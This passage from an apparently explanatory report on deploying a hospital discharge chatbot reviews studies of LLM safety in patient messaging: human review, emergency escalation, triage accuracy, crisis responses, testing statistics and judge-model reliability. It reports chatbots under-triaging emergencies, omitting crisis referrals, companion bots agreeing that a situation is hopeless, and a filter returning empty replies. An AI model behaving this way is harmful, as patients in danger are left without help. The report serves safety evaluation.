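Some operators have a person approve every answer. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish diabetes assistant that drafts replies, with a clinician validating each one before the patient receives it. This kind of checking removes errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes.

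According to the same review, omissions are harder to spot than mistakes because the reader has to notice what isn't on the page. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of 50 draft discharge notes, which found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. Most of the omissions mattered little, since physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

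Reviewers also tend to trust what the machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than in most real products, and rating mammograms differs from reviewing chat messages. Still, a nurse who has approved two hundred good drafts is in a similar state of mind when a bad one arrives. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health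 professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Adding the machine's explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

Having people review AI drafts also saves less work than operators hope. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts AI prepared for them. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, which added to the reading. One trial in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that access to drafts increased reading time and did not change reply time. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with physicians' real replies, using 146,000 conversations from 10,105 patients (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time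 When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often lacked clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

In one simulation in the speech-note review, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, approving all 10,000 answers at the invented hospital would take roughly 750 hours a month, the work of four or five full-time nurses. Reading only the 544 alarms would take about 41 hours. Both figures are probably too high, because a chat answer is shorter than a clinical note, but the ratio between them does not depend on the pace.

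Reading only the alarms is also risky, because most are false and the nurse may dismiss some real ones. Boulanger cites research in which clinicians overrode from about half to 96% of medication safety alerts. If the nurse wrongly releases one in five (an invented rate) of the 84 unsafe answers that the checker stopped, 17 of them reach patients. With the 9 that the checker missed, 26 unsafe answers reach patients each month, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 72%.

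The hospital can try to reduce this problem by showing the nurse the question and the leaflet before the draft, so that she considers what the answer needs before reading the model's version. It can also slip in a few drafts with known errors each week to measure how often its reviewers catch them. Both measures are inexpensive, though the benefit of changing the order is only a reasonable guess.

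### Delay and streamed answers

Most chat applications stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. A checker that needs the whole answer comes too late, because the patient has already started reading. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 briefly showed forbidden advice that a patient could have read.

The safest remedy is to hold the answer until the checks are done. Hard rules add a few thousandths of a second. Ji and colleagues' small checkers take about 0.3 seconds per claim and GPT-4.1 takes about 2.1, so checking the four claims in the answer about paracetamol and swimming one after another would take 1.2 or 8.4 seconds. If the model takes five seconds to write the answer (an invented figure), the patient waits a little over six seconds with the small checkers. Checking all the claims at once would shorten the wait. Human approval can take hours, as it did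 for the hospital chatbot with expert verification.

A compromise is to check and release one sentence at a time. This works for a banned phrase or an excessive dose. It fails when a sentence is safe only if the next one follows, as in "Restart your blood thinner tomorrow. If you have kidney disease, wait for a call from the ward." If the model omits the second sentence, the checker can't detect the omission until the answer ends, and by then the patient has read the first.

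If the hospital already uses a router to sort messages by subject, the router can let answers about parking stream to the user and hold answers about medicines and symptoms until they have been checked. Fixed text doesn't need checking, so when the software recognises an emergency, it can show the warning immediately while the model is still writing the rest of the answer, which might be wrong.

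## Passing urgent cases to people and emergency services

A checker can hold back a bad answer, but a patient with a clot also needs someone to act. The hospital has to decide in advance how an urgent message reaches a person and what the patient sees while waiting. The settings in the right-hand column are invented.

| Decision | Options | Setting for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers escalation | Phrases, combinations of symptoms, measurements, a failed check, an empty answer | A symptom on the clinicians' list, a failed check on a dose, or an empty answer |
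| What decides | A hard rule, a trained classifier, the model itself | A rule or a classifier, whichever reacts, with the model as the last resort |
| What the patient sees at once | Nothing, a generated answer, fixed text | Fixed text with the emergency number |
| Who receives the case | Emergency service, ward nurse, pharmacist, crisis line | The patient calls the emergency number, and the ward nurse also gets the case |
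| How fast | Minutes, hours, next working day | A nurse opens it within five minutes |
| What happens when nobody is available | The case waits, or it moves to someone else | It moves to the doctor on call, and the patient learns that nobody has read it yet |

The second decision depends on how well language models recognise emergencies by themselves.

### Twenty emergencies at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic study of September 2026 comes closest to the hospital's situation. Prabha and colleagues wrote 250 questions that patients might ask after an operation and put them to three versions of an assistant, all built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first version answered only from a knowledge graph that software had extracted from the clinic's texts. The second used ordinary retrieval and gave the model the eight closest passages. The third combined the two methods and fell back on the second version's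 answer for 112 questions. Three clinicians rated all 750 answers without knowing which version had produced them, and each answer received the rating that the majority gave it.

| Handled correctly | Knowledge graph only | Document retrieval | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 questions | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 200 routine questions | 49.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 30 out-of-scope questions | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
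| 20 emergencies | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| of these, 14 severe | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| of these, 6 intermediate | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The figures for routine questions can be calculated from the published counts. The gap between 94.8% and 96.8% is a difference of five questions and may be due to chance. The gap between routine questions and emergencies is much larger. Five of the combined version's six mistakes on clinical questions were on emergencies.

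Both versions with document retrieval missed the same two severe cases. One patient had a hot, painful, swollen leg on one side, which suggests a clot, and the other had suddenly lost feeling in an arm. The first closely resembles the discharge assistant's patient with the swollen calf. The intermediate cases included infected wounds and dislodged drains, which need the surgical team the same day rather than an ambulance. Prabha and colleagues sorted the emergencies by severity only after the test, and six cases are too few for a reliable rate. Even for all 20, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 53.1% to 88.8%, which would mean 22 to 94 misses a month among the invented hospital's 200 emergencies.

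Prabha and colleagues tested the emergency instruction in the system prompt only in combination with a router, so the 75% is the result of both, and the effect of each alone is unknown. The paper's methods describe a "prompt-level" policy that told all three versions to direct emergencies to urgent care. Its step-by-step algorithms also include a routing step that checks each question for emergency patterns before any search, and the discussion describes a rule-based classifier ahead of the model. All three versions shared these safeguards. If a fixed rule had settled every emergency before the search, all three would have had the same score, but the knowledge-graph version handled 13 correctly and the other two handled 15 each. Some emergencies must have got past the router, and their outcome then depended on the model, the prompt and the retrieved text.

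They draw four requirements from the misses:

1. Strict keyword rules should send critical symptoms, such as swelling of one limb, straight to the emergency services without involving the model.
2. A clinician should review the reply to any message with a possible sign of an emergency before the patient gets it.
3. Nobody should use such a system for unsupervised emergency triage until prospective tests show that it catches enough critical cases.
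4. The system as tested suits only settings where a qualified clinician reviews every answer.

Following the second requirement literally could kill a patient, who might wait twenty minutes for someone to approve the advice to call an ambulance. Fixed text avoids this delay. The fourth requirement rules out the discharge assistant in its present form, and that conclusion is hard to dispute on this evidence.

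The study showed a weakness in the first requirement. Its knowledge graph used rules to match patients' words to clinical terms, and these failed to connect "can I have a bath?" with the entry on showering, or an itchy scar with wound pruritus. Keyword rules for emergencies will fail on some patients' wording in the same way.

### Emergencies that models play down

The Mayo Clinic's test covered one specialty and one model. Xiao, Liao and colleagues ran a larger test on breathing problems, reported in November 2026 in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They put 150 questions, 50 of them describing emergencies, to three consumer chatbots and repeated each one in a separate conversation about ten days later. Respiratory physicians rated the answers against a standard fixed in advance. The table gives numbers of questions.

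| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warning signs recognised (of 50 emergencies) | 44 | 39 | 34 |
| Right level of urgency (of 50 emergencies) | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Rated as not urgent enough (of 50 emergencies) | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Same clinical advice both times (of 150 questions) | 141 | 134 | 127 |

The second and third rows don't account for 4, 6 and 8 of the emergencies. An answer can't be too urgent for an emergency, so the missing cases should be answers that gave no recommendation, but the paper reports only 2, 3 and 6 such answers across all 150 questions. The second row is therefore safer to use. By that measure, even the best chatbot failed to give the right urgency in 16% of emergencies.

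On retest, the advice for 6% to 15% of questions changed in a way that could alter what a patient does. In 2, 5 and 8 pairs of answers, the urgency shifted by at least two levels out of five, or between emergency care and routine or home care. Xiao and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites without an operator's system prompt, and the suppliers could have changed something between the two rounds. The results describe the hospital's starting point, before it adds any instructions.

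Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that OpenAI's health product gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, in which the researchers varied the patient's race and sex, the remarks of relatives and other details. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system made no such error in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

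The explanations given with the asthma answers matter more to the hospital than the percentage. The system mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. A clot after a knee operation can present the same difficulty, because the patient feels fairly well and reports symptoms that are common after surgery.

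Reassurance from family or friends also affected borderline cases. When the description included it, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% when it did not. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable, so this is less worrying than the asthma result, but the hospital still has reason to include "my wife says I'm fussing" in its test messages.

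### Suicidal crises

Some patients who have gone home in pain will write that they no longer want to live. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations of this kind, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation had its own list of things a good reply should do, and three judge models checked the replies against it. The best model met 93.3% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, while Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%.

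Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one required step towards help in 35.3% of cases. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the replies that left out a step and found that most offered some route to a person, though an incomplete or generic one. In 5.5% of the conversations, the model had offered no route at any point. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 2% of patients whose crisis the model fully recognised would get no route to help.

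In 18% of the 200 conversations, the final reply gave no route to a person or emergency services. In about a fifth of the longer of these conversations, the model had given a route earlier but left it out of the final reply. Keeping the crisis number at the top of the screen would fix that without changing the model.

Models also didn't respond much better as the danger grew, scoring an average of 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner linking to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, and more reliably when the patient had no method in mind than when the patient had one. For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only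 his symptoms, and in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

If the hospital lets its assistant retrieve a patient's records, a normal blood result could distract the model from the sentence in the patient's message that signals danger. The software should check that message for danger before adding anything else.

The details of a referral can also be wrong. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often couldn't give accurate information about them. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Ordinary software should store and supply telephone numbers, because a language model can easily get them slightly wrong.

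The character an operator gives the assistant may also matter. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with publicly available chatbots. GPT-5.4 counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that a situation is hopeless. Companion apps, which play a friend or partner, averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. However, the general chatbot Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, so the companion role doesn't fully explain the harmful behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.1 and 1.4, but nearly half of their conversations still contained at least one instance. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgements. A prompt that asks for warmth and agreement makes the discharge assistant more like a companion app.

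### Rules, classifiers and the model as a last resort

A hard rule can check measurements as well as phrases. Momin and Mansoor (2025), in *Cardia-AI*, describe a prototype for heart patients that scans each message for set warning signs, including chest pain, fainting and a persistently fast heartbeat, before passing the message to the model. If it finds one, it offers ways to contact emergency services or the clinical team. Momin and Mansoor didn't measure how many emergencies the scan would catch. The heartbeat check is a promising use of a hard rule because a smartwatch supplies a number, so the rule doesn't have to interpret anyone's wording.

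Rules can also combine a symptom with what the hospital knows about the patient. Swelling in one leg means little in most people, but if a patient had a knee operation six days ago, the rule can treat "calf" or "leg" together with "swollen", "tight" or "balloon" as a possible clot, even if he doesn't mention his breathing. That rule would have flagged the patient with the swollen calf, and it covers one of the two severe cases the Mayo Clinic's assistant missed.

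A trained classifier can catch wording that nobody listed, and the conversational model can respond to cases the classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) analyzed 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the safety classifier had missed. In 77 of those, the conversational model gave the user the 988 number.

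That second layer is impressive, but the count is incomplete. A judge model chose which sessions clinicians read, so any crisis it also missed isn't among the 80. Clinicians therefore read another 600 conversations chosen at random. They found a crisis in six, and the model had given crisis resources in all six. *Beyond Simulations* concludes that complete failures occur in at most 0.5% of conversations, but 99% of those conversations contained no crisis and so couldn't fail in this way. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% per crisis.

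The hospital should therefore let either the rule or the classifier trigger escalation, and keep the emergency instruction in the prompt for cases that both miss. It should also escalate when the model returns nothing, because an empty reply looks to a patient like a broken website. One model in Rein and colleagues' test gave an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of the supplier's content filter. The filter was active in 34.2% of conversations with signs of escalating agitation and in 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

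### Wide and narrow triggers

If the rule and the classifier together catch 90% of the hospital's 200 emergencies, the other 20 reach the model. If the model handles 75% of those, the Mayo Clinic's overall rate, it misses 5. If it handles 50%, the rate for intermediate cases, it misses 10. Ten is the better number to plan with, because the emergencies that get past the triggers will mostly be those described in unusual words or with undramatic symptoms. Either number exceeds the two misses a month that the hospital tolerates. To stay within two, the triggers would have to catch 96% of emergencies if the model handles 75% of the rest, and 98% if it handles half.

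Triggers that catch more emergencies usually stop more harmless messages too. For example, if the triggers flag 5% of the other 9,800 questions, staff receive 490 false alarms along with the 180 real cases. The table compares this setting with a narrower and a wider one, and all the rates, including the 5% here, are invented.

| Triggers | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed if the model handles 75% of the rest | Missed if it handles 50% |
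|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 160 (80%) | 98 (1%) | 62% | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 180 (90%) | 490 (5%) | 27% | 5 | 10 |
| Wide | 196 (98%) | 1,470 (15%) | 12% | 1 | 2 |

Only the wide setting meets the tolerance, and only if staff treat every alarm seriously, which they probably won't. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85% and 99% of alarms from monitors and other medical devices needed no action. It had recorded 80 deaths linked to such alarms in three and a half years. Staff who hear false alarms all day turn the volume down, respond late or stop noticing, which is known as alarm fatigue. A message on a screen is easier to ignore than a sound. If nurses dismiss one in twenty of the 196 real emergencies (about 10) because seven alarms in eight are false, the wide setting does no better than the medium one.

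Narrowing the triggers can make the application miss urgent cases, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. Nurses complain about each false alarm to whoever maintains the list, but nobody complains about a missed case on the day it happens, because the patient thinks the answer was fine. If the hospital adjusts the list only in response to complaints, the list will get narrower over time. One safeguard is to require a clinician to read a sample of the messages that the list would no longer catch after a proposed change.

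The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by using different thresholds for the warning and for the alert to staff. Patients need only a few seconds to read the emergency number, so the wide setting can control when it appears, and the medium setting can control which cases go to a nurse. Patients can also tire of warnings. In the wide setting, about one harmless question in seven brings up the emergency number, and if one in ten of those patients goes to the emergency department, there will be 147 needless visits a month. For the weaker signals, a conditional warning fits better: "If one leg is more swollen than the other, or you are short of breath, call the emergency number now."

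### From the warning to a person

When there is a strong signal of an emergency, the patient should first see the fixed warning, which should be one sentence with a phone number to press. A generated answer can be too slow and too long for a frightened person. The Mayo Clinic's assistant took 4.6 to 10.7 seconds on average to respond, and its answers with document retrieval ran to about 130 words at the reading level of a final-year school pupil.

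It usually makes more sense for the patient to call an ambulance, and for the ward to check that he has, than for the software to call by itself. The emergency service would also receive the software's false alarms, and the caller has to say where the patient is and whether he is still conscious. Cases of intermediate severity need a different recipient. A patient whose drain has come out should reach the surgical team that day, and if a rule sends him to the emergency number instead, he learns to distrust that advice.

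The nurse who receives the case should see the patient's own words, the operation and its date, a phone number, the trigger that flagged the case and the text the patient has already seen. A summary written by the model could leave out the detail that made the case urgent. She also needs a button to close the case and one to pass it on, so that two nurses don't each assume the other has phoned.

Such plans tend to fail at night. If messages arrive evenly through the day and night and nobody watches the queue from ten in the evening until seven in the morning, about 250 of the month's 670 alarms in the medium setting arrive while the desk is empty, and about 68 of those are real emergencies. A timer can pass an unopened case to the doctor on call after five minutes and to the hospital's switchboard after ten. In the meantime, the patient's screen has to show the true status: "Nobody has read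 your message yet. Do not wait for us. Call the emergency number." Showing "A nurse will contact you shortly" at three in the morning may be more dangerous than offering nothing, because the patient will stay at home and wait.

If the hospital can't staff the queue at night, it can switch off questions about symptoms during those hours and show only the emergency number and the out-of-hours telephone line. Patients lose some useful answers but still know whom to call.

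### What developers fix and what the law requires

The model itself provides some protection. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, operators may restrict what the model talks about, but it should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks some rules, including the ban on encouraging self-harm, above anything an operator or a user writes. If the hospital's prompt contained the line "Discuss nothing but wound care", a model trained in this way should still tell a patient with chest pain to get help.

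These documents describe what the developers aim for in training. GPT-4 met that aim in the emergencies that Weissman and colleagues tested, but the results for asthma and suicidal thoughts show the limits of such training. A model can apply such a rule only after it recognises that a life is at risk, and most of the failures above were failures to recognise the risk. The banner in ChatGPT Health is part of OpenAI's own app, so an operator who builds on an OpenAI model can't count on it appearing.

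At least two American states have mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots, although Liao and colleagues write that none exist. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator maintains a protocol against producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. People harmed by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they made such referrals.

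The discharge assistant probably falls outside both laws. They cover chatbots that keep up a personal or social relationship with the user, and they exempt various business uses such as customer service. The emergencies they address are suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that misses a heart attack breaks neither law. Neither law specifies what share of crises the protocol has to detect, so an operator could publish a protocol and display the right telephone number but still miss most users in crisis.

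## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

The hazard table requires the assistant to handle 99% of emergencies correctly. To test this, the hospital has to send it messages for which clinicians have already decided what a good answer contains, and count the failures.

### Building the test set

Every topic in the hazard table needs its own cases, because an overall score would again hide the emergencies. The procedure runs as follows.

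1. Clinicians collect messages and telephone notes on each topic. For each case, they write down what the answer must contain, what it must not contain, and whether the case is an emergency. They do this before anyone has seen an answer.
2. Testers reword the cases as patients and relatives would type them, and place some of them late in a long conversation about something else.
3. They set aside a third of the cases, which the people who write the prompt never see.
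4. They send every case through the finished application several times and keep all the answers.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, worded each of 19 mental health cases as a clinician's note, a relative's plain account and a patient's hurried message. The clinician's note on depression lists "low mood, anhedonia, low energy", while the patient's message has "cant focus on anything, and im barely getting thru work". Many of the 41 models they tested answered clinicians as a consultant would and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. A hospital that tests with a nurse's wording may therefore measure behaviour that its patients never see.

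Flathers and colleagues used no system prompt, which is appropriate for studying models but not for deciding whether to release an application. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their title, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. The model may write a good warning that the router blocks, or that appears below the edge of a small phone screen. It may also miss an emergency that the phrase list catches. Only a test of the complete application, on the screen that patients use, counts all these cases correctly.

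### Average success and success every time

Suppose question *i* passes with probability *p*ᵢ on each run, and the test has *n* questions. Two different scores are then possible:

average success = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

success on all *k* runs = (*p*₁ᵏ + … + *p*ₙᵏ) / *n*

The table compares two invented versions of the assistant on ten questions.

| Version | Behaviour | Average success | Success on all five runs |
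|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes each question with a probability of 90% | 90% | 59% |
| B | Always passes nine questions and never passes the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If patients ask the ten questions equally often, both versions fail the same number of patients, so the average is the score to compare with the hazard table. The second score helps to find the cause. Version B's failure probably has a fixed cause that someone can correct, such as a missing leaflet. Version A's failures occur by chance, so a tester who runs each question once per test will see different failures in each test and may wrongly think that a new prompt has fixed them.

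Testers need more than *k* runs of each question to estimate the second score. If a question passes *c* of *r* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* passes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *r*. For *k* = 5, nine passes in ten runs give 126/252, or 50%. The reliable@10 score described earlier applies the same idea to ten wordings instead of ten runs.

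Some test reports count a question as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That makes sense for a programmer who can try five pieces of code and keep the one that works. If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.5, the score for *k* = 5 is 97%, but a patient who asks once has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

### What a clean test proves

The 3/*n* rule used earlier follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

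*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996), rounded up. For a bound of 1%, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the hospital has to test 299 different emergencies without a miss. The same calculation gives the test size for the other topics in the invented hazard table.

| Topic | Success rate required | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
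| Emergency symptoms | 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Doses of prescribed medicines | 99.5% | 598 | 947 |
| Wound infection | 98% | 149 | 236 |
| Sick pay | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Appointments | 95% | 59 | 93 |

Even a good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no misses. An assistant that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half of what the hospital tolerates, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. A test of 773 cases that allows three misses gives the same assurance, and this assistant would pass it 46% of the time. The hospital has to choose the number of cases and the allowed misses before it starts. If it adds cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, the bound no longer holds.

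Testing many versions also makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the team tests ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the team will have adjusted the prompt to fit them. The hospital should keep the hidden third for the version it means to release, and replace those cases once it has used them.

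### Why repeats are not new cases

A tester might run 30 emergencies ten times each, see no misses in 300 runs, and claim a miss rate below 1%. The runs of one question aren't independent, though. If the assistant recognises a hot, swollen leg once, it will probably do so again, and this reveals nothing about a drain that has come out. For *q* questions with *r* runs each, a standard approximation of the number of independent cases is

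*qr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same question. At *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 cases and the bound is 5.5%. At *ρ* = 1, they are worth 30 and the bound is about 10%. A test without failures gives no information about *ρ*, so the safe choice is to count the 30 questions.

Testing several wordings of one case has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the test of ChatGPT Health, for example, 64 responses came from only two emergencies.

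The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test, and questions about real emergencies are hard to collect. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, drew 1,000 patient queries from online consultation platforms. A doctor kept the 227 that described undiagnosed symptoms in words alone and asked for advice. Of these, 40 were highly urgent. At 40 per 1,000 queries drawn, finding 299 such cases would take about 7,500 queries.

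Testers will therefore invent most of their emergencies, and these are probably easier to recognise than real ones. A nurse describing a blood clot will tend to include the symptoms that give it away, because she knows what they are and a patient with a swollen calf doesn't. The hospital can check for this difference in a silent trial, in which nurses answer the real messages and the assistant writes answers that are never sent. With 200 emergencies a month, the trial would collect 299 in about six weeks.

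### Judges that agree with themselves

The test sizes in the table add up to 1,164 cases without any failures. Running each case five times gives 5,820 answers, more than clinicians will want to read, so the hospital may use a judge model to grade some of them. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) examined whether such judges give the same grade for the same reason each time.

Four models each wrote performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented employee profiles, which made 320 texts. The same four models then judged the texts against lists of yes-or-no questions and gave a reason for each answer. Each model judged each text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgements. The software always took the most probable token.

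Average agreement between runs was 99.3% or higher in both applications, for factual and stylistic questions alike. To compare the reasons, software extracted the central number, quotation or assertion from each reason and grouped the extracts that had nearly the same meaning. The table shows the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question for the judge | Runs that gave the same reason |
|---|---|
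| Does the review contain the required phrase about growth? | 99.2% |
| Does it include at least two project examples? | 95.9% |
| Is its tone constructive? | 70.9% |
| Does the career statement show empathy? | 53.2% |
| Does it feel action-oriented? | 35.2% |
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19.4% |

The judges repeatedly gave the same verdict on length but different word counts, such as 185 and 192, at most one of which can be right. An auditor who saw only the verdicts would think the check was sound.

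Shergadwala treats it as a similar failure when a judge's reasons on matters of style vary between runs, which seems too strict. A career statement can contain several energetic verbs, and a judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may be right both times. Even a wrong word count often leads to the right verdict if the text is well below the limit. The study didn't compare the verdicts with correct ones, so it doesn't show how many were wrong. It does show that repeating a judge's verdict doesn't validate it, since a judge that receives identical text and always picks the most probable token will rarely change its verdict.

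Studies that compare judges with people report weaker results. In *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), four small models graded 49 answers against rules on matters such as data protection. They agreed with the annotations in 51.5% to 69.1% of cases, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points. Large models should do better. Reis and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how clearly 240 answers referred patients to a doctor, and compared its ratings with those of two physicians using weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For Claude's answers, the judge agreed with the physicians (0.60) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.58). For Grok's answers, its agreement with the physicians was much lower (0.42) than theirs with each other (0.71). A judge that works well on one model's answers may therefore need to be checked again when the hospital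 changes models.

### Gradings that should stay with experts

Shergadwala left out all conditional instructions ("if X, do Y"). When an answer lacks Y, a judge given only that answer can't tell whether the model broke the rule or X was false. The hospital's emergency instruction is conditional, so the judge also needs the patient's message and the clinicians' decision on whether it describes an emergency.

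| What needs grading | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|
| The fixed warning, the phone number, the length, banned phrases | Ordinary software |
| Whether the answer fits the question, stays in scope and is easy to read | A judge model, with clinicians regrading a sample |
| Whether a message describes an emergency | Clinicians, before the test |
| Whether advice on symptoms or doses suits this patient, and whether an omission matters | Clinicians and pharmacists |
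| Whether a refusal leaves the patient without help | The nurses who would have taken the call |

Clinicians should also test the judge on answers they know to be dangerous, to measure what share it finds. The random sample in the German rheumatology study contained too few dangerous answers to measure this. If a judge finds a share *c* of the failures, a test of *n* cases with no alarms shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/(*cn*). At *c* = 90%, the hospital needs 332 emergencies instead of 299, and at 50% it needs 598.

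### How a new version can lose a safety behaviour

A test result applies only to the model version that the hospital tested. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, studied how the use of medical disclaimers varied between versions. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions drawn from online searches, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model is not a medical professional and can't replace one. Advice to see a doctor didn't count.

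The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. These averages are based on few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. Comparisons within a product family are more useful to an operator about to upgrade.

| Earlier version | Answers with a disclaimer | Later version | Answers with a disclaimer |
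|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 16.5% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| Grok Beta | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to explain medical images. For mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 11.7% of answers. Under the same product name, the August version added one to 1.7% of answers and the November version to none.

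Later studies don't show a consistent decline in caution. In November 2026 Flathers and colleagues reported that 11% of 35,055 answers on mental health contained a disclaimer, with no clear pattern across model generations, and that 85% advised consulting a professional. Reis and colleagues counted disclaimers and such advice together, and found at least one of them in nearly all the answers that four models gave in July 2025. On back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images. GPT-4o had almost stopped adding disclaimers to its answers about chest X-rays by late 2024, but in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* it added them to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays.

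The rate evidently depends on the subject, the wording of the request and the definition, so the hospital cannot use a published figure to predict what its assistant will do. The differences Sharma and colleagues found between versions are more informative because every model received the same questions.

Losing a disclaimer may do little harm. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers had only a weak and inconsistent link with people's stated willingness to seek a second opinion, and the hospital can also have software add the disclaimer. Losing a behaviour that the hospital relies on but never asked for is more dangerous. GPT-4 told patients to call the emergency services without being instructed to, and a hospital that got used to that might never have written a test for it. The test set should cover every behaviour that the hospital relies on, including those the prompt doesn't mention.

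### Changes that nobody announces

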